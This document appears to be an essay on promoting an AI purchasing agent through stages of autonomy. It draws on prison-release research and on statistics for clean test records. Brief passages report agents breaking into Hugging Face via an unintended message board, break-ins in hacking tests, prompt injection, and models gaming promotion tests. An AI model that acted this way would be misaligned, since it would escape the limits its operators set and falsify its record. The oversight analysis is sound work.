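A pass would then deserve more trust, but how much more depends on the share of reckless agents the test catches. The firm can't learn that share from the sandbox alone. It has to compare agents' test results with what they later do in real work, so some agents must leave the sandbox before anyone knows how good the test is. Stage 1 would let the firm start that comparison at little risk, because the supplies agent has no secrets and can't buy anything at that stage.

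## Partial freedom between the sandbox and the open internet

The supplies agent passes through four stages between the sandbox and the open internet. Each stage delays the agent from doing the whole job, and stages 2 and 4 also require an employee to spend time on approvals. In return, the firm should get either fewer failures or knowledge it couldn't gain in the sandbox. Prisons have used several kinds of partial freedom for decades. Some studies compare these arrangements with staying in prison and others with ordinary parole, and the results depend heavily on which comparison is used.

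### Halfway houses

A halfway house in Iowa resembles a high-security college dormitory. The average one holds 80 to 100 people, about four to a small room, as Logan Lee explained in *Transitional housing and recidivism* (2023), an American Economic Association interview about his study. The study relied on the chance assignment of prisoners to case managers and found no reduction in reimprisonment from halfway houses compared with parole.

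People who went to a halfway house returned to prison sooner. Within six months of release, roughly the time that residents spend in the house, their chance of returning was 14.4 percentage points higher than it would have been on parole, according to the appendix to Lee's study. That is a very large difference, since only 11 percent of everyone in the study returned within six months. The gap was 3.8 points after one year and 8.5 points after three, but neither is statistically significant. Some residents who would have returned to prison anyway may have done so months earlier.

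Over three years, halfway houses raised returns to prison for technical violations by 14.4 points. They lowered returns for new crimes by about 6 points, but that could be chance. Lee had expected the extra violations, since people with more opportunities to fail are more likely to fail. He also found that returns for violent crimes rose, which he had not expected, while returns for drug and public order crimes fell.

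Living among many other former prisoners may be part of the problem. Houses with more than 105 residents raised returns to prison by about 22 percentage points, compared with 11 to 14 for smaller ones. This is consistent with size making a difference, but the estimates for the smaller houses are too imprecise to establish it.

Lee thinks some people need a halfway house, though far fewer than Iowa sends to one. They are hard to identify. Among prisoners whom the state classed as low risk, the houses cut returns to prison for new crimes by 21 percentage points. But those prisoners went back to prison about as often as the ones classed as high risk (47 and 46 percent), so the classification may not be a good measure of risk.

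*The Effects of Halfway Houses on Criminal Recidivism* (Wong, Neilsen and colleagues, 2025) combined nine studies and found no difference between residents and comparison groups in arrests, convictions or incarceration. Lee also found no benefit, and Lee's overall difference after three years could be chance, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Most of the harm in Iowa appears only when we separate returns to prison by cause and date, because the extra violations and the smaller number of new crimes partly cancel out in a single three-year total.

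The methods also differ. The John Howard Society of Canada's *Halfway houses do not reduce recidivism* explains that the studies Wong's team combined compared residents with similar people who had not lived in a halfway house. If officials sent riskier people to the houses, that comparison makes the houses look worse than they are. Lee's method avoids this selection effect, but it covers only borderline cases in one state. The programmes in the review may also have varied widely, and the average effect of good and bad houses can be zero.

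An earlier review, *Halfway Out*, also covered nine studies but reached the opposite conclusion. Its combined estimate was that residents had about 27 percent higher odds of success. If 45 percent of people would otherwise have returned to prison, an effect of that size would reduce the figure to about 39 percent. With so few studies, adding or dropping a handful can change the result, so we can conclude only that halfway houses do not reliably reduce reoffending.

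### Work release

Work release in Washington State lasts up to six months at the end of a sentence. Participants live in a residential facility, have about ten days to find a job, typically have to work 40 hours a week, and make their own way to work, usually by bus. The Washington State Institute for Public Policy's *Does Participation in Washington's Work Release Facilities Reduce Recidivism?* (2007) compared 11,413 participants with 3,913 people who were eligible but did not take part. Within three years, 58 percent of the participants had a new conviction, compared with an estimated 61 percent if they had not taken part. For felonies, the figures were 45 and 47 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. There was no difference for violent felonies.

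The institute adjusted for age, criminal record and similar factors, but each facility also had its own admission rules, and the researchers could not observe all of them. They expected any remaining bias to make work release look more effective than it was.

Early results made the programme look better than it was. Participants spent their nights in the facility, so they had less opportunity to offend, and after four months they had committed far fewer violent felonies than the comparison group. The gap had narrowed by twelve months and was gone by thirty-six. The institute extended each participant's follow-up by the number of days spent on work release to make the comparison fair. Similarly, an agent with a £300 limit on each order will have few expensive failures because it has less opportunity for them, so its record under the limit is weak evidence of what it would do without one.

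*An Outcome Evaluation of a Prison Work Release Program* (Duwe, 2014) matched 1,785 participants in Minnesota's work release programme with the same number of similar prisoners. Work release reduced reoffending by 16 percent but increased revocations for technical violations by 78 percent, according to the Inter-American Development Bank's *Minnesota Prison Work Release Program*. Participants were also more likely to find work and worked more hours, but their hourly pay was no better. The programme excluded high-risk prisoners, so the results may not apply to them.

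The two randomised trials of work release that Duwe describes, both from the 1970s, found no reduction in reoffending. The Florida trial had only 188 participants and 93 controls. By the usual standards, a trial needs about 4,200 people in each group to distinguish a reoffending rate of 58 percent from one of 61 percent, so the Florida trial could easily have missed a benefit as small as Washington's.

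The Washington State Institute for Public Policy's *Work release* combines nine results covering about 24,000 participants and finds a small reduction in crime that narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.061). At reoffending rates like Washington's, that means roughly one or two fewer reoffenders in every hundred. Work release can still be worthwhile because it costs slightly less than the prison time it replaces.

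Minnesota also tried a version without the shared building. In 2020, because of the pandemic, it sent 158 lower-risk prisoners to private homes up to three months early and required them to contact their supervising agents whenever they went out. The Minnesota Department of Corrections' *Evaluation of the Expanded Work Release Program (EWRP)* (2022) compared them with 389 similar prisoners who had served their full terms. Within a year, just under 8 percent of the early group had a new conviction, compared with nearly 15 percent of the others. About 30 percent of the early group and 28 percent of the others had a new arrest. The early group also had more revocations (7 percent compared with 4 percent), but the difference was not statistically significant.

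Staff had chosen the 158 carefully, which may partly explain the group's success, and the small number probably helped too. When Washington and Texas released thousands of people early to relieve overcrowding in the late 1970s and 1980s, the first groups did about as well as other prisoners, but later groups went back to prison more often. The Minnesota Department of Corrections mentions overstretched supervision as a possible cause in both states, and longer criminal records in Washington. A firm could have a similar problem if it kept adding agents to a stage without adding people to supervise them.

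### Short leaves and part-time custody

Home leave is a furlough that a prisoner spends with family. Cheliotis (2008) reviewed studies of home leave and work release in *Reconsidering the effectiveness of temporary release* and concluded that both can reduce reoffending. The evidence is better for home leave. The College of Policing's *Release on temporary licence* (2015), a British summary, reports that four of the five home-leave studies in his review found significantly less reoffending. Of 11 studies of work release, six found no significant difference of any kind and only two found less reoffending.

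Another six studies looked at a single scheme that combined work release with intensive drug treatment. They found less reoffending and less drug use, but the treatment may have caused this rather than the work release.

The College of Policing warns that many sources of bias remain, because some studies gave little detail about who took part or how researchers adjusted for other differences. Prisons are also likely to grant leave to the people they trust most. All the studies were American, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

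Under semi-liberty in France, a person is free on weekdays to work, train or see family, and spends nights and weekends in custody. A judge can allow someone with a short sentence to serve all of it this way. *Prison, Semi-Liberty and Recidivism* (Monnery, Wolff and Henneguelle, 2019) compared 353 people who served their sentences in semi-liberty with 1,092 who served theirs in prison. Within about five years, 49 percent of the semi-liberty group and 64 percent of the prison group had committed another crime that led to a conviction.

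Judges had chosen lower-risk people for semi-liberty. Almost half of that group had no earlier convictions, compared with 29 percent of the prison group. After adjusting for such differences, Monnery and colleagues estimated that people from semi-liberty who had not yet reoffended were 22 to 31 percent less likely to do so at any given time than those from prison. The estimated reduction in reoffending shrank from about 18 percentage points after one year to 9 after five, averaged over eight ways of matching the two groups.

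The judges had also seen police files and heard from the offenders, information the researchers didn't have. The researchers therefore calculated how large an effect a hidden difference would need to have on both the judges' choices and reoffending to eliminate the benefit, and concluded that it would have to be extreme. This is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than random assignment.

*Better at Home than in Prison?* (Henneguelle, Monnery and Kensey, 2016), another French study, supports the idea that people do better outside prison, and it used a stronger method to deal with selection. It found that letting people serve their whole sentence at home with an electronic tag reduced reconviction within five years by 6 or 7 percentage points.

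### From isolation to the street

Some prisoners have no intermediate stage. They go straight from an isolation unit, where they may have spent months or years alone in a cell, to the street. In one year, 24 American states released about 10,000 people this way, according to The Hamilton Project.

Researchers in Washington State studied what happened to such prisoners. The pilot study, *Recidivism of Supermax Inmates* (Lovell and Johnson, 2004), matched each of 242 men who had spent at least three continuous months in isolation with a man who had not, using eight factors that predict new felonies, such as past convictions and age at first offence. *Recidivism of Supermax Prisoners in Washington State* (Lovell, Johnson and Cain, 2007) found that men from isolation committed new felonies more often than their matches overall, but the difference could have been chance. The men who went directly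 from isolation to the community did significantly worse than their matches, and reoffended sooner than men who had left isolation at least three months before release.

Those three months in an ordinary prison may have helped. The men still in isolation on their last day may also have been the ones staff considered most dangerous. Mears and Bales (2009), in *Supermax Incarceration and Recidivism*, found no evidence that it mattered how close to release a person had been in isolation. Harm from abrupt release is therefore plausible but unproven.

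The people who run an agent may need time to adjust to its wider access, even though the agent doesn't. If the firm moved the supplies agent from the sandbox to the open internet in a day, the staff would face every new problem at once, including faults in their own logs and payment limits.

### Rules that loosen with good conduct

Hawken and Kleiman's plan, graduated reintegration, would release prisoners early into supervised flats and loosen the rules week by week. Each flat would legally count as a cell, with a camera on every outside door. A participant who complied for a week might have the curfew moved from 6:00 to 6:30 in the evening, or might choose a visitor or more control over the weekly budget instead. In general, rewards would last until the participant lost them through misconduct, and sanctions would be temporary. The flats would be scattered, partly because an earlier study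 of housing programmes had found more injected drug use and police contact among people in shared accommodation.

Hawken and Kleiman also point out that ordinary parolees must remember many rules, and that officials whose only sanction is prison tend to ignore many breaches. Hawken and Kleiman expected most participants to break a rule occasionally.

Illinois was due to begin the first practical test in the winter of 2016–17. The pilot went ahead in public housing provided by a local housing authority, according to the NYU Marron Institute's *Reentry Housing Support in Illinois*. The pilot also became a model for a 75-unit state housing programme for former prisoners. But the institute's account gives no figures on reoffending, and there seems to be no published evaluation, so we don't know whether loosening the rules step by step worked.

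A different Illinois programme housed 122 people between 2020 and 2022. Their recidivism was about a third lower than that of a comparison group, according to the Illinois Justice Project. The programme combined housing with food, clothing, job placement and caseworkers who stayed in touch. This result supports giving people homes and help, but it does not test whether granting privileges in stages works.

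Illinois work release centres give residents more freedom in stages. Residents start at level one, and staff decide every 30 days whether to move them up, up to level four. Every level requires at least 35 hours of work a week, progress on personal goals and good discipline. The higher levels allow more personal time outside, sometimes including nights with family.

The Illinois Criminal Justice Information Authority's *Differences in Recidivism Outcomes of Illinois Prison Work Release Centers* followed 1,580 people who left these centres in 2016 and 2017. Police had rearrested 52 percent of them by the end of 2021, and about 14 percent had gone back to prison by the end of 2020. The study had no comparison group, so these figures can't show whether the levels helped. People who stayed less than a year were more likely to be rearrested, but many of them may have left early for reasons that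 also made them more likely to reoffend.

### What the stage replaces

These results look less contradictory when we sort the programmes by what they replaced. Semi-liberty in France and work release in Washington replaced time in prison, and participants did somewhat better. Iowa's halfway houses replaced ordinary parole, and residents did no better and returned to prison sooner. Lee sees the same pattern in the wider research. He told the American Economic Association that prison seems to be the worst option, halfway houses slightly better and parole better still.

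The evaluation of a partial-release programme depends more on what it is compared with than on its name. The Washington State Institute for Public Policy's *Community-based correctional facilities (halfway houses)* combines seven results and finds slightly more crime among residents, though the increase is not statistically significant (p = 0.071). One of the studies it draws on, by Routh and Hamilton, also appears in the institute's more favourable review of work release, because it concerns work release from a halfway house. The institute estimates that work release saves about $600 per participant because it treats it as a substitute for prison, while a halfway house costs about $10,000 because it treats it as an addition to ordinary release.

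Hawken and Kleiman anticipated this problem. They did not want graduated reintegration used for people who would otherwise be on parole, because it would cost more than parole and allow less freedom.

The pattern may not hold for agents, because confinement harms them much less than it harms people. But a firm should consider what the agent would be doing without the stage. Suppose the supplies agent places 25 orders a week at about £40 each, and 2 percent of them are wrong. The mistakes would cost at most about £20 a week. If an employee who costs £20 an hour spent three minutes approving each order, the approvals would cost £25 a week.

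Stage 2 is therefore hard to justify as a permanent substitute for stage 3, at least for small orders that the firm can return. It is much easier to justify in place of another month in the sandbox, because it shows the firm what the agent would order in real conditions before the agent spends any money.

### Four differences between the programmes

The programmes also differ in how much they resemble life after release, what participants lose if they fail, who they live with and how many rules they must follow. No study has varied these features one at a time, so any claim about their importance is an inference, and applying it to AI agents requires a further inference.

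Work release and home leave let people practise what they will have to do later, such as keeping a job or living with their families. This may be part of the reason they have better results than halfway houses, but not all of it, because residents of Iowa's halfway houses also look for work. The value of giving an agent partial freedom is that the firm can see it do the real job.

A stage also reveals nothing unless it allows some failures. In Washington, 2.6 percent of participants committed a felony while on work release, and 22 percent did not complete the programme and were released from prison instead. These failures happened while the state could still withdraw a person's freedom quickly. The John Howard Society of Canada reports that about 90 percent of Canadian parolees complete day parole, the stage spent in a halfway house, and that nearly 90 percent then complete full parole. When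 nearly everyone passes, passing does little to identify the few who will fail later. The society suggests that many prisoners could safely leave much earlier.

Who people live with may matter too. The violence in Iowa, the good results from electronic tagging at home in France and Minnesota's release to private homes suggest that it is better not to house former prisoners together. But Washington's work release participants also lived together and did slightly better than people who stayed in prison.

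Agents can influence one another by exchanging text. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had shared what they knew through a message board that nobody meant them to have. Outsiders can also steer an agent through prompt injection. Bad influence on an agent therefore comes from whoever can put text in front of it, and an operator can cut off that access much more easily than a prison can separate its residents.

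More rules bring more violations, even if conduct stays the same. Suppose an agent has a 0.1 percent chance of harmlessly breaking each of its rules on each task, and does 200 tasks. With three rules, it has a 55 percent chance of a clean record. With twenty, the chance is less than 2 percent. A firm that compared the two records could easily conclude, wrongly, that the agent with twenty rules behaved worse.

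For agents, the firm can often avoid this by replacing a rule with a technical limit. An agent can't exceed a spending limit that the payment system enforces, whereas a prisoner can walk out during a curfew. A rule is still useful if breaking it would reveal something about how the agent would do the later job. For example, if the supplies agent may order only from the cheapest approved supplier, each breach shows that it has misread a price or ignored an instruction, and either fault would matter more with larger orders. Breaking a rule that every report must begin with the date would reveal much less.

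By this reasoning, a middle stage is worth having if the agent does a small amount of the work it will do later, with real consequences that the firm can tolerate. A stage that only adds rules is likely to produce violations and little information. The prison research is consistent with this idea but does not prove it, and nobody appears to have tested it on agents in a controlled comparison.

### Applying the test to the supplies agent

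The four middle stages differ in how well they meet this test:

| Stage | Part of a later job that the agent does | What a mistake could cost | Who can write what the agent reads | Rules the agent could break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds products, prices and delivery dates | Almost nothing, if the stock list is invented | Approved suppliers and any outside sellers on their sites | Few, because the allowlist blocks other sites |
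| 2 | Decides what to order and drafts the emails | Whatever the approver misses | The same people, and anyone who can email the firm | Instructions on what to buy and what to reveal |
| 3 | Buys without asking | Up to £1,500 a week | The same people as at stage 2 | The same instructions; the payment system enforces the spending limits |
| 4 | Finds and judges unfamiliar suppliers | A bad purchase that the approver misses, or a leak | Anyone with a website | Instructions on what to search for and what to type into forms |

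If the agent simply browses for two weeks in stage 1 and nothing goes wrong, the firm learns only that its allowlist works. It would learn more by asking the agent for the price, pack size and delivery date of 200 products and having an employee check the answers. An agent that misreads 3 percent of prices would make about six mistakes, enough for the firm to see whether they have a common cause, such as prices that exclude tax. The firm can't learn much else from this stage because the stakes are too low.

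Stage 2 is a better rehearsal because the agent makes nearly every decision that it will later make alone. The firm can lose much of that benefit if it doesn't keep the agent's original drafts. Suppose the agent asks for 40 boxes of paper instead of 40 reams, and the employee corrects the order before approving it. The purchase record will show a sensible order, and the agent will appear ready for stage 3. The firm should therefore save each draft as the agent wrote it and count the corrections. For a few orders each week, the employee could also decide what to buy before seeing the draft, which would reveal mistakes that look reasonable.

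Stage 3 gives the agent too much freedom at the start. The firm spends about £4,000 a month on supplies, or roughly £920 a week, so a limit of £1,500 lets the agent do the whole job from the first day. The firm could instead start by letting it buy only paper and toner, from one supplier, for up to £200 a week. At five orders a week, the firm would see 50 orders in ten weeks and risk at most £2,000. If 2 percent of orders go wrong, it would have about a 64 percent chance of seeing at least one mistake. That is not much evidence, but it would come from real orders, and someone could count the goods delivered.

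The firm should also check who can write on the approved sites. A supplier's site where only the supplier writes the product descriptions is safer than a large marketplace where anyone can list a product. If the firm runs several agents, they shouldn't be able to leave notes for one another unless the job requires it.

Stage 4 introduces the open web but only partly prepares for stage 5. The firm sees how the agent searches among unfamiliar sellers, and an employee can see whether it proposes buying from a fake shop. But the employee still approves every purchase, so the firm never sees how the agent would deal with an unfamiliar seller if nobody were checking.

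The firm could fill this gap with a separate copy of the agent that has no email account, no negotiated prices and a prepaid card holding £50. That copy could buy small items from unfamiliar shops without approval, while the main agent kept its stage 4 restrictions. The firm could lose at most £50 on purchases, and it would be useful to learn if some parcels never arrived. The copy would have to buy as a guest, without opening accounts or agreeing to subscriptions, because those could commit the firm to more than the card's balance.

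## Deciding when an agent moves up a stage

After a few months at stage 2, the supplies agent has drafted 300 orders without a mistake, and the firm has to decide whether to let it buy some things without asking. The record is weaker evidence for promotion than most people would guess.

### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose an agent fails on each run with some unknown probability p, and the result of one run has no bearing on the next. The chance of one clean run is 1 − p, so the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves reasonably possible, we look for the p at which such a record would turn up only 5 percent of the time:

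(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If an agent completes n runs without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, a failure rate of 1 percent is still possible. At that rate, an agent given 1,000 tasks a day would fail about ten of them.

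| Clean runs | Failure rate still possible | Failures at 1,000 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100 a day |
| 300 | 1% | 10 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every ten days |

One failure in 300 runs raises the bound from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent, and the tester needs about 470 runs in total to bring it back to 1 percent.

Drug companies use the same rule when nobody in a trial has suffered a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, says the rule also works for subgroups, such as patients of one age. If only 30 of the agent's 300 clean drafts were for a new supplier, the upper bound for that supplier is 3/30, or 10 percent. The guide also warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. Because 3/n is an upper bound, the agent's actual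 error rate may be far lower.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends that medical reviewers who see a report of zero harm ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, and how many patients they followed for how long. The formula accounts only for the number of patients.

The failures people fear most are much rarer than 1 in 300. In its first review of hacking tests, Anthropic found that six of 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, a tester who made 10,000 runs would see no break-in about 65 percent of the time. The tester would need about 70,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

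That rate is only a rough guide. With only six events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 11,000 to 1 in 64,000. Four of the six runs came from the same scenario. If we count three incidents instead of six runs, the rate is 1 in 47,000, and a test of 10,000 runs would have about an 81 percent chance of showing no incidents. The review also missed a fourth incident.

The rate also comes from an unusual setting, in which the models' task was to break into something. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour. An agent that orders stationery may break into systems far less often than 1 run in 23,500, but it may fail in ways that no hacking test would reveal.

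### Failures that come in bursts

The rule of three assumes runs are independent, but agents' runs rarely are. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give several reasons why software failures cluster. A program may receive a series of similar inputs that trigger the same fault, or one failure may corrupt its internal state and make the next more likely. Its surroundings may also become harder to handle, as when driving conditions suddenly change for a self-driving car.

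All of this can happen to the supplies agent. If a supplier redesigns its website, the agent may misread every price until somebody notices. If it saves the wrong pack size in its notes, it may repeat the mistake in every later order.

An agent is more likely to get a clean record if its failures cluster. Salako and Zhao use a model in which the chance of failure depends on whether the previous run failed. Suppose an agent fails on 1 percent of runs overall but has a 90 percent chance of failing again after each failure, so its failures come in bursts of about ten. It would have a 73 percent chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, compared with 5 percent if its failures were independent. For an agent that fails in such bursts, 300 clean runs are still consistent with a failure rate of almost 9 percent.

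Salako and Zhao also reach two counterintuitive results. If an assessor has too little confidence in a system at the start, a long clean record can eventually reduce that confidence further, and in some cases a clean record is less reassuring than one with a few failures. Suppose an agent orders the same toner from the same page 1,000 times without failing. A reliable agent would produce that record, but so would an unreliable one repeating a single easy task. A few scattered failures would at least show that the runs differed.

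The firm should therefore collect runs that cover different products and suppliers, including some awkward cases such as an out-of-stock item. To be cautious, it could also count all the orders the agent placed on one supplier's site in one day as a single run.

### Failures that matter more than others

A failure count gives an unwanted toner order the same weight as a £60,000 payment to a fraudster. The six break-ins in Anthropic's review also differed in seriousness.

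One solution is to set a separate standard for severe failures. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI, forbids promotion if the AI has made any critical error during the evaluation period. A firm should have such a rule, but satisfying it is weak evidence that severe failures are rare. To show that fewer than 1 order in 10,000 would lead to a severe loss, the firm would need 30,000 clean orders, which would take 23 years at 25 orders a week.

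The firm therefore has to rely on technical limits for severe failures, and needs the agent's record only to judge whether its ordinary mistakes are rare enough.

### When the agent changes

A new model, tool or set of instructions can make part of an agent's record obsolete. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes that an agent's authority should depend on evidence that is still valid and applies to the agent's current state. When something changes, the operator re-examines only the evidence that depended on it.

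Evidence about an agent can stop applying even if its model and tools stay the same. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent tested in calm markets. If the market is severely disrupted, Shajari's software might reduce the agent's trading limit or require a person's approval. It would also reject an order authorised under the old limit but still waiting in a queue. The software followed its own rules in simulated trading scenarios, but these tests didn't show that it prevents harm.

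For the supplies agent, a partial reset might work like this:

| What changes | What the firm can keep | What starts again |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Tests of the payment limits and the allowlist | Every count of the agent's mistakes |
| The instructions on pack sizes | The record on choosing products and suppliers, if old cases still come out right | The count of quantity errors |
| A new tool for reading invoices | The record on tasks that don't use the tool | The record on tasks that do, and the check for dangerous combinations |
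| A new supplier | The record with existing suppliers | The record with the new one |

The firm should be wary of treating a change of instructions as minor, since a short note from the operator was enough to stop Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's replays.

Saved test cases make resets quicker. *Soei* (2026), a design for supervising coding agents, replays earlier tests and automatically withdraws some of an agent's freedom if a model upgrade makes the results worse. If the supplies firm had saved 300 past orders with the correct answers, it could try a new model on all of them in an afternoon. The firm would learn whether the model could still read prices and count reams, but it would learn little about how the model handles situations the saved orders don't include.

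Without replays, frequent updates limit how much the firm can learn. If it changes the model every eight weeks, each version will handle only 200 live orders. Even if a version handled all 200 without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent, and the firm would have to start counting again with the next version.

### A published promotion rule

Weber and Taneja point out in *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) that many schemes for grading agents describe the levels but not the evidence for moving between them. Schemes that do give a rule often include a minimum period. *HAIF* recommends at least three work cycles for the first promotion, five for the second and eight for the third, along with a low error rate and confirmation that the team has the resources for the checks needed at the next level. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), a design for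 agents that repair computer networks, requires good results on every measure for a minimum period.

A minimum period has some value because certain problems arise only at particular times of the month or year. An agent that has never worked through a month's end or a supplier's annual price rise hasn't shown that it can handle one. But the minimum period should supplement a count of tasks.

The Digital Apprentice rule relies mainly on how often a person has to correct the agent. Weber and Taneja, of the company Pheo, apply it to each skill separately. They divide the agent's work into batches of equal size and calculate the share of outputs in each batch that needed correction. The agent moves up only if it meets these conditions:

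- The correction rate in the latest batch is lower than it was three batches earlier.
- The correction rate is also below a fixed ceiling.
- If the firm has a validated way to score quality, a large enough share of the latest batch reaches the required score.
- A person explicitly authorises the promotion, and the system records it.

Weber and Taneja leave the batch size and the thresholds to the user. Suppose the supplies firm chooses batches of 50 orders and a ceiling of 5 percent, and the employee corrects 9, 6, 4 and then 2 orders in successive batches. The correction rate has fallen from 18 to 4 percent, so the agent meets the first two conditions. If it also passes the quality check, the purchasing manager can promote it.

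The rule that a person must authorise the move is a good one, because someone has to take responsibility for it, and that person may know something that isn't in the numbers.

The requirement that corrections fall is less convincing. It makes some sense for the Digital Apprentice, which uses people's stored corrections to guide later work, so a fall suggests that the method is working. But an agent that makes no mistakes from the start would fail the requirement, because its correction rate can't drop below zero. The requirement also lets some agents through by luck. If an agent never improves and its true correction rate stays at 4 percent, a batch of 50 will have fewer corrections than the batch three earlier about 40 percent of the time.

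Batches of 50 are also too small to show that an agent is below the ceiling. Two corrections in 50 is an observed rate of 4 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 12 percent. The firm could look at all the work since the last relevant change instead of only the latest batch.

Weber and Taneja ran a small pilot that measured the quality of a system's answers, but did not test whether the rule promotes the right agents. It used 40 to 60 prompts for each arrangement, and an AI model scored the answers on six criteria, such as whether they gave a realistic next step. The average score rose from 0.717 with simple document retrieval to 0.957 after the system organised an expert's methods and style into a guide. The score fell to 0.930 when the topic shifted, then recovered when the system changed how it composed its answers.

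One of the six qualities, called "safety boundary", measured whether advice was suitably limited and not coercive. The pilot did not measure whether an agent would do harm if it could act alone, and even 60 runs without a failure would not rule out a 5 percent failure rate. Weber and Taneja present the pilot as an illustration of the mechanism, not a general result.

### Few mistakes, or few checks

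Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate can mean that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking. Suppose the supplies agent gets 10 percent of its drafts wrong and the employee notices 40 percent of the errors. The correction rate will be 4 percent, so the agent will pass if the ceiling is 5 percent.

Boredom makes this worse. An employee who starts carefully and gradually loses interest will make fewer corrections each month, even if the agent hasn't improved. The correction rate will then be low and falling, which under the rule counts in favor of moving the agent up.

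Weber and Taneja recommend checking the reviewer's attention by occasionally planting errors. The firm could mix 20 wrong drafts in with the real ones over several weeks. If the reviewer catches 8, the firm can estimate that 40 percent of real errors are being caught and divide the 4 percent correction rate by 0.4 to get an estimated error rate of 10 percent. Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate, since the true share caught could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 64 percent, but even that would keep the firm from mistaking a 10 percent error rate for 4 percent.

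The planted errors should resemble the agent's own, such as ordering boxes of paper instead of reams. If the firm plants an order for 4,000 staplers, almost anyone will catch it, and the reviewer will look more careful than they are. The payment system also needs to recognise planted drafts so it can block any the reviewer approves.

### Earned release and scheduled release

A firm could avoid these difficulties by promoting agents on a fixed date. From the 1970s, many American states moved from letting parole boards decide when to release prisoners towards fixed sentences.

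Georgia's parole board announced in 1997 that people convicted of certain crimes, mostly assault and robbery, would have to serve at least 90 percent of their sentences. *How Should Inmates Be Released from Prison?* (Kuziemko, 2013) compares how outcomes changed for these prisoners and for prisoners the rule did not affect. Returns to prison within three years rose by about 5 to 7 percentage points among the affected prisoners relative to the other group, from a base of roughly 22 percent. The affected prisoners also completed fewer rehabilitation programmes and, with the most extreme cases excluded, broke more prison rules. Their average time served rose by only about two months, so the main change was probably that they lost the hope of early release.

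However, correcting some coding errors and leaving out returns to prison for technical violations reduces the estimated rise in reoffending to about 3 points, which could be due to chance.

Arizona's reform is a better test of the incentive. For crimes committed from 1994, the state required people to serve at least 85 percent of their sentences. *The consequences of Truth in Sentencing* (Green-Lowe, 2022) explains that judges responded by giving sentences about 20 percent shorter, so the time people served hardly changed. *Truth in Sentencing, Incentives and Recidivism* (Macdonald, 2024) compared people on either side of the cutoff date. Those who could no longer earn early release broke rules 22 to 55 percent more often, and their enrolment in education was 24 percent lower. They were also 4.8 percentage points more likely to reoffend.

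The estimate for Arizona has changed between versions. Macdonald's *Essays in the economics of crime* (2021) put the increase in returns to prison at 7 points. Green-Lowe concludes that people reoffended more because they took part in fewer programmes, but the evidence does not establish this. Kuziemko points out that the hope of parole may also lead people to do things that prisons don't record, such as making peace with their families. Together, the two reforms make it likely that people prepare better when preparation can earn their release, but how much this reduces crime is uncertain.

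Discretion may also help by letting a board hold back the people it considers most dangerous. In 1981, Georgia released hundreds of prisoners early because its jails were overcrowded. Kuziemko found that, among those who had served the same time, people the board had recommended for longer stays were more likely to return to prison. This suggests that the board could recognise risk. But those people had also unexpectedly had their time cut the most, and the leniency itself may have affected them.

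A study from Quebec suggests that release by a parole board can also help people whom some members would release and others would not. Quebec assigns board members to hearings at random, and some grant parole more readily than others. *Parole, Recidivism, and the Role of Supervised Transition* (Arbour and Marchand, 2022) uses these differences to estimate that parole reduced reoffending within five years by 8 percentage points.

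The case for judgement also applies to agents. If the firm promoted agents on a fixed date, it would move up one that had made three bad orders the day before, as well as one that had made none in months. The firm has each agent's record, so it makes sense to base the decision on that.

The incentive to prepare carries over from parole much less well, because an agent with a fixed model won't prepare for its own promotion. The incentive applies instead to the team that wants the agent promoted. That team has a reason to repair the agent's tools and clarify its instructions, which is useful, but it also has a reason to adjust the agent until it passes.

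If a developer trains a model against the promotion test, the model may learn to pass the test without getting better at the job. A model trained on the same 300 purchase orders that appear in the test, for example, may memorise the answers or learn to recognise the sort of order that appears in tests. By contrast, a prisoner who takes a bookkeeping course only to impress the parole board may still learn bookkeeping.

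This can happen even without training. Suppose a team writes 20 versions of the agent's instructions, each with a true failure rate of 1 percent. Each version has a 5 percent chance of completing 300 independent runs without a failure, so there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one will. If the team submits only that version, its clean record will look like evidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent. To correct for the 20 attempts, the firm would have to require about 600 clean runs from each version.

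The firm can reduce the problem by having someone outside the team choose the final test cases, keeping them secret and replacing them after each attempt. The team should also report how many versions it tried. Live orders are harder to learn in advance, since nobody knows what the firm will run out of next month.

### Promoting the supplies agent

Suppose the 300 drafts seemed free of errors only because the firm had saved just the versions the employee approved. The firm now saves every original draft and, after finding several quantity errors, has rewritten the instructions on pack sizes. Eight weeks later, the agent has drafted another 200 orders. The firm is considering a limited move to stage 3, letting the agent buy only paper and toner from one supplier, for up to £200 a week.

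Forty of the 200 drafts were for these products, and the employee corrected none of them. The firm had also planted 20 errors, and the employee caught 15 of them, or 75 percent. The 40 drafts therefore count as about 30 perfectly checked drafts, and by the rule of three, the error rate could be as high as 10 percent.

Whether 10 percent is too high depends on whether approval saves more than it costs. Each approval takes three minutes of an employee's time, which costs £1. If a wrong order of paper or toner costs £15 in postage and staff time to return, and approval catches 75 percent of errors, then each approval saves an average of £11.25 times the error rate. Approval therefore pays for itself only if the agent gets more than about 9 percent of these orders wrong. The firm can't quite rule that out from the agent's record, so it shouldn't promote the agent yet.

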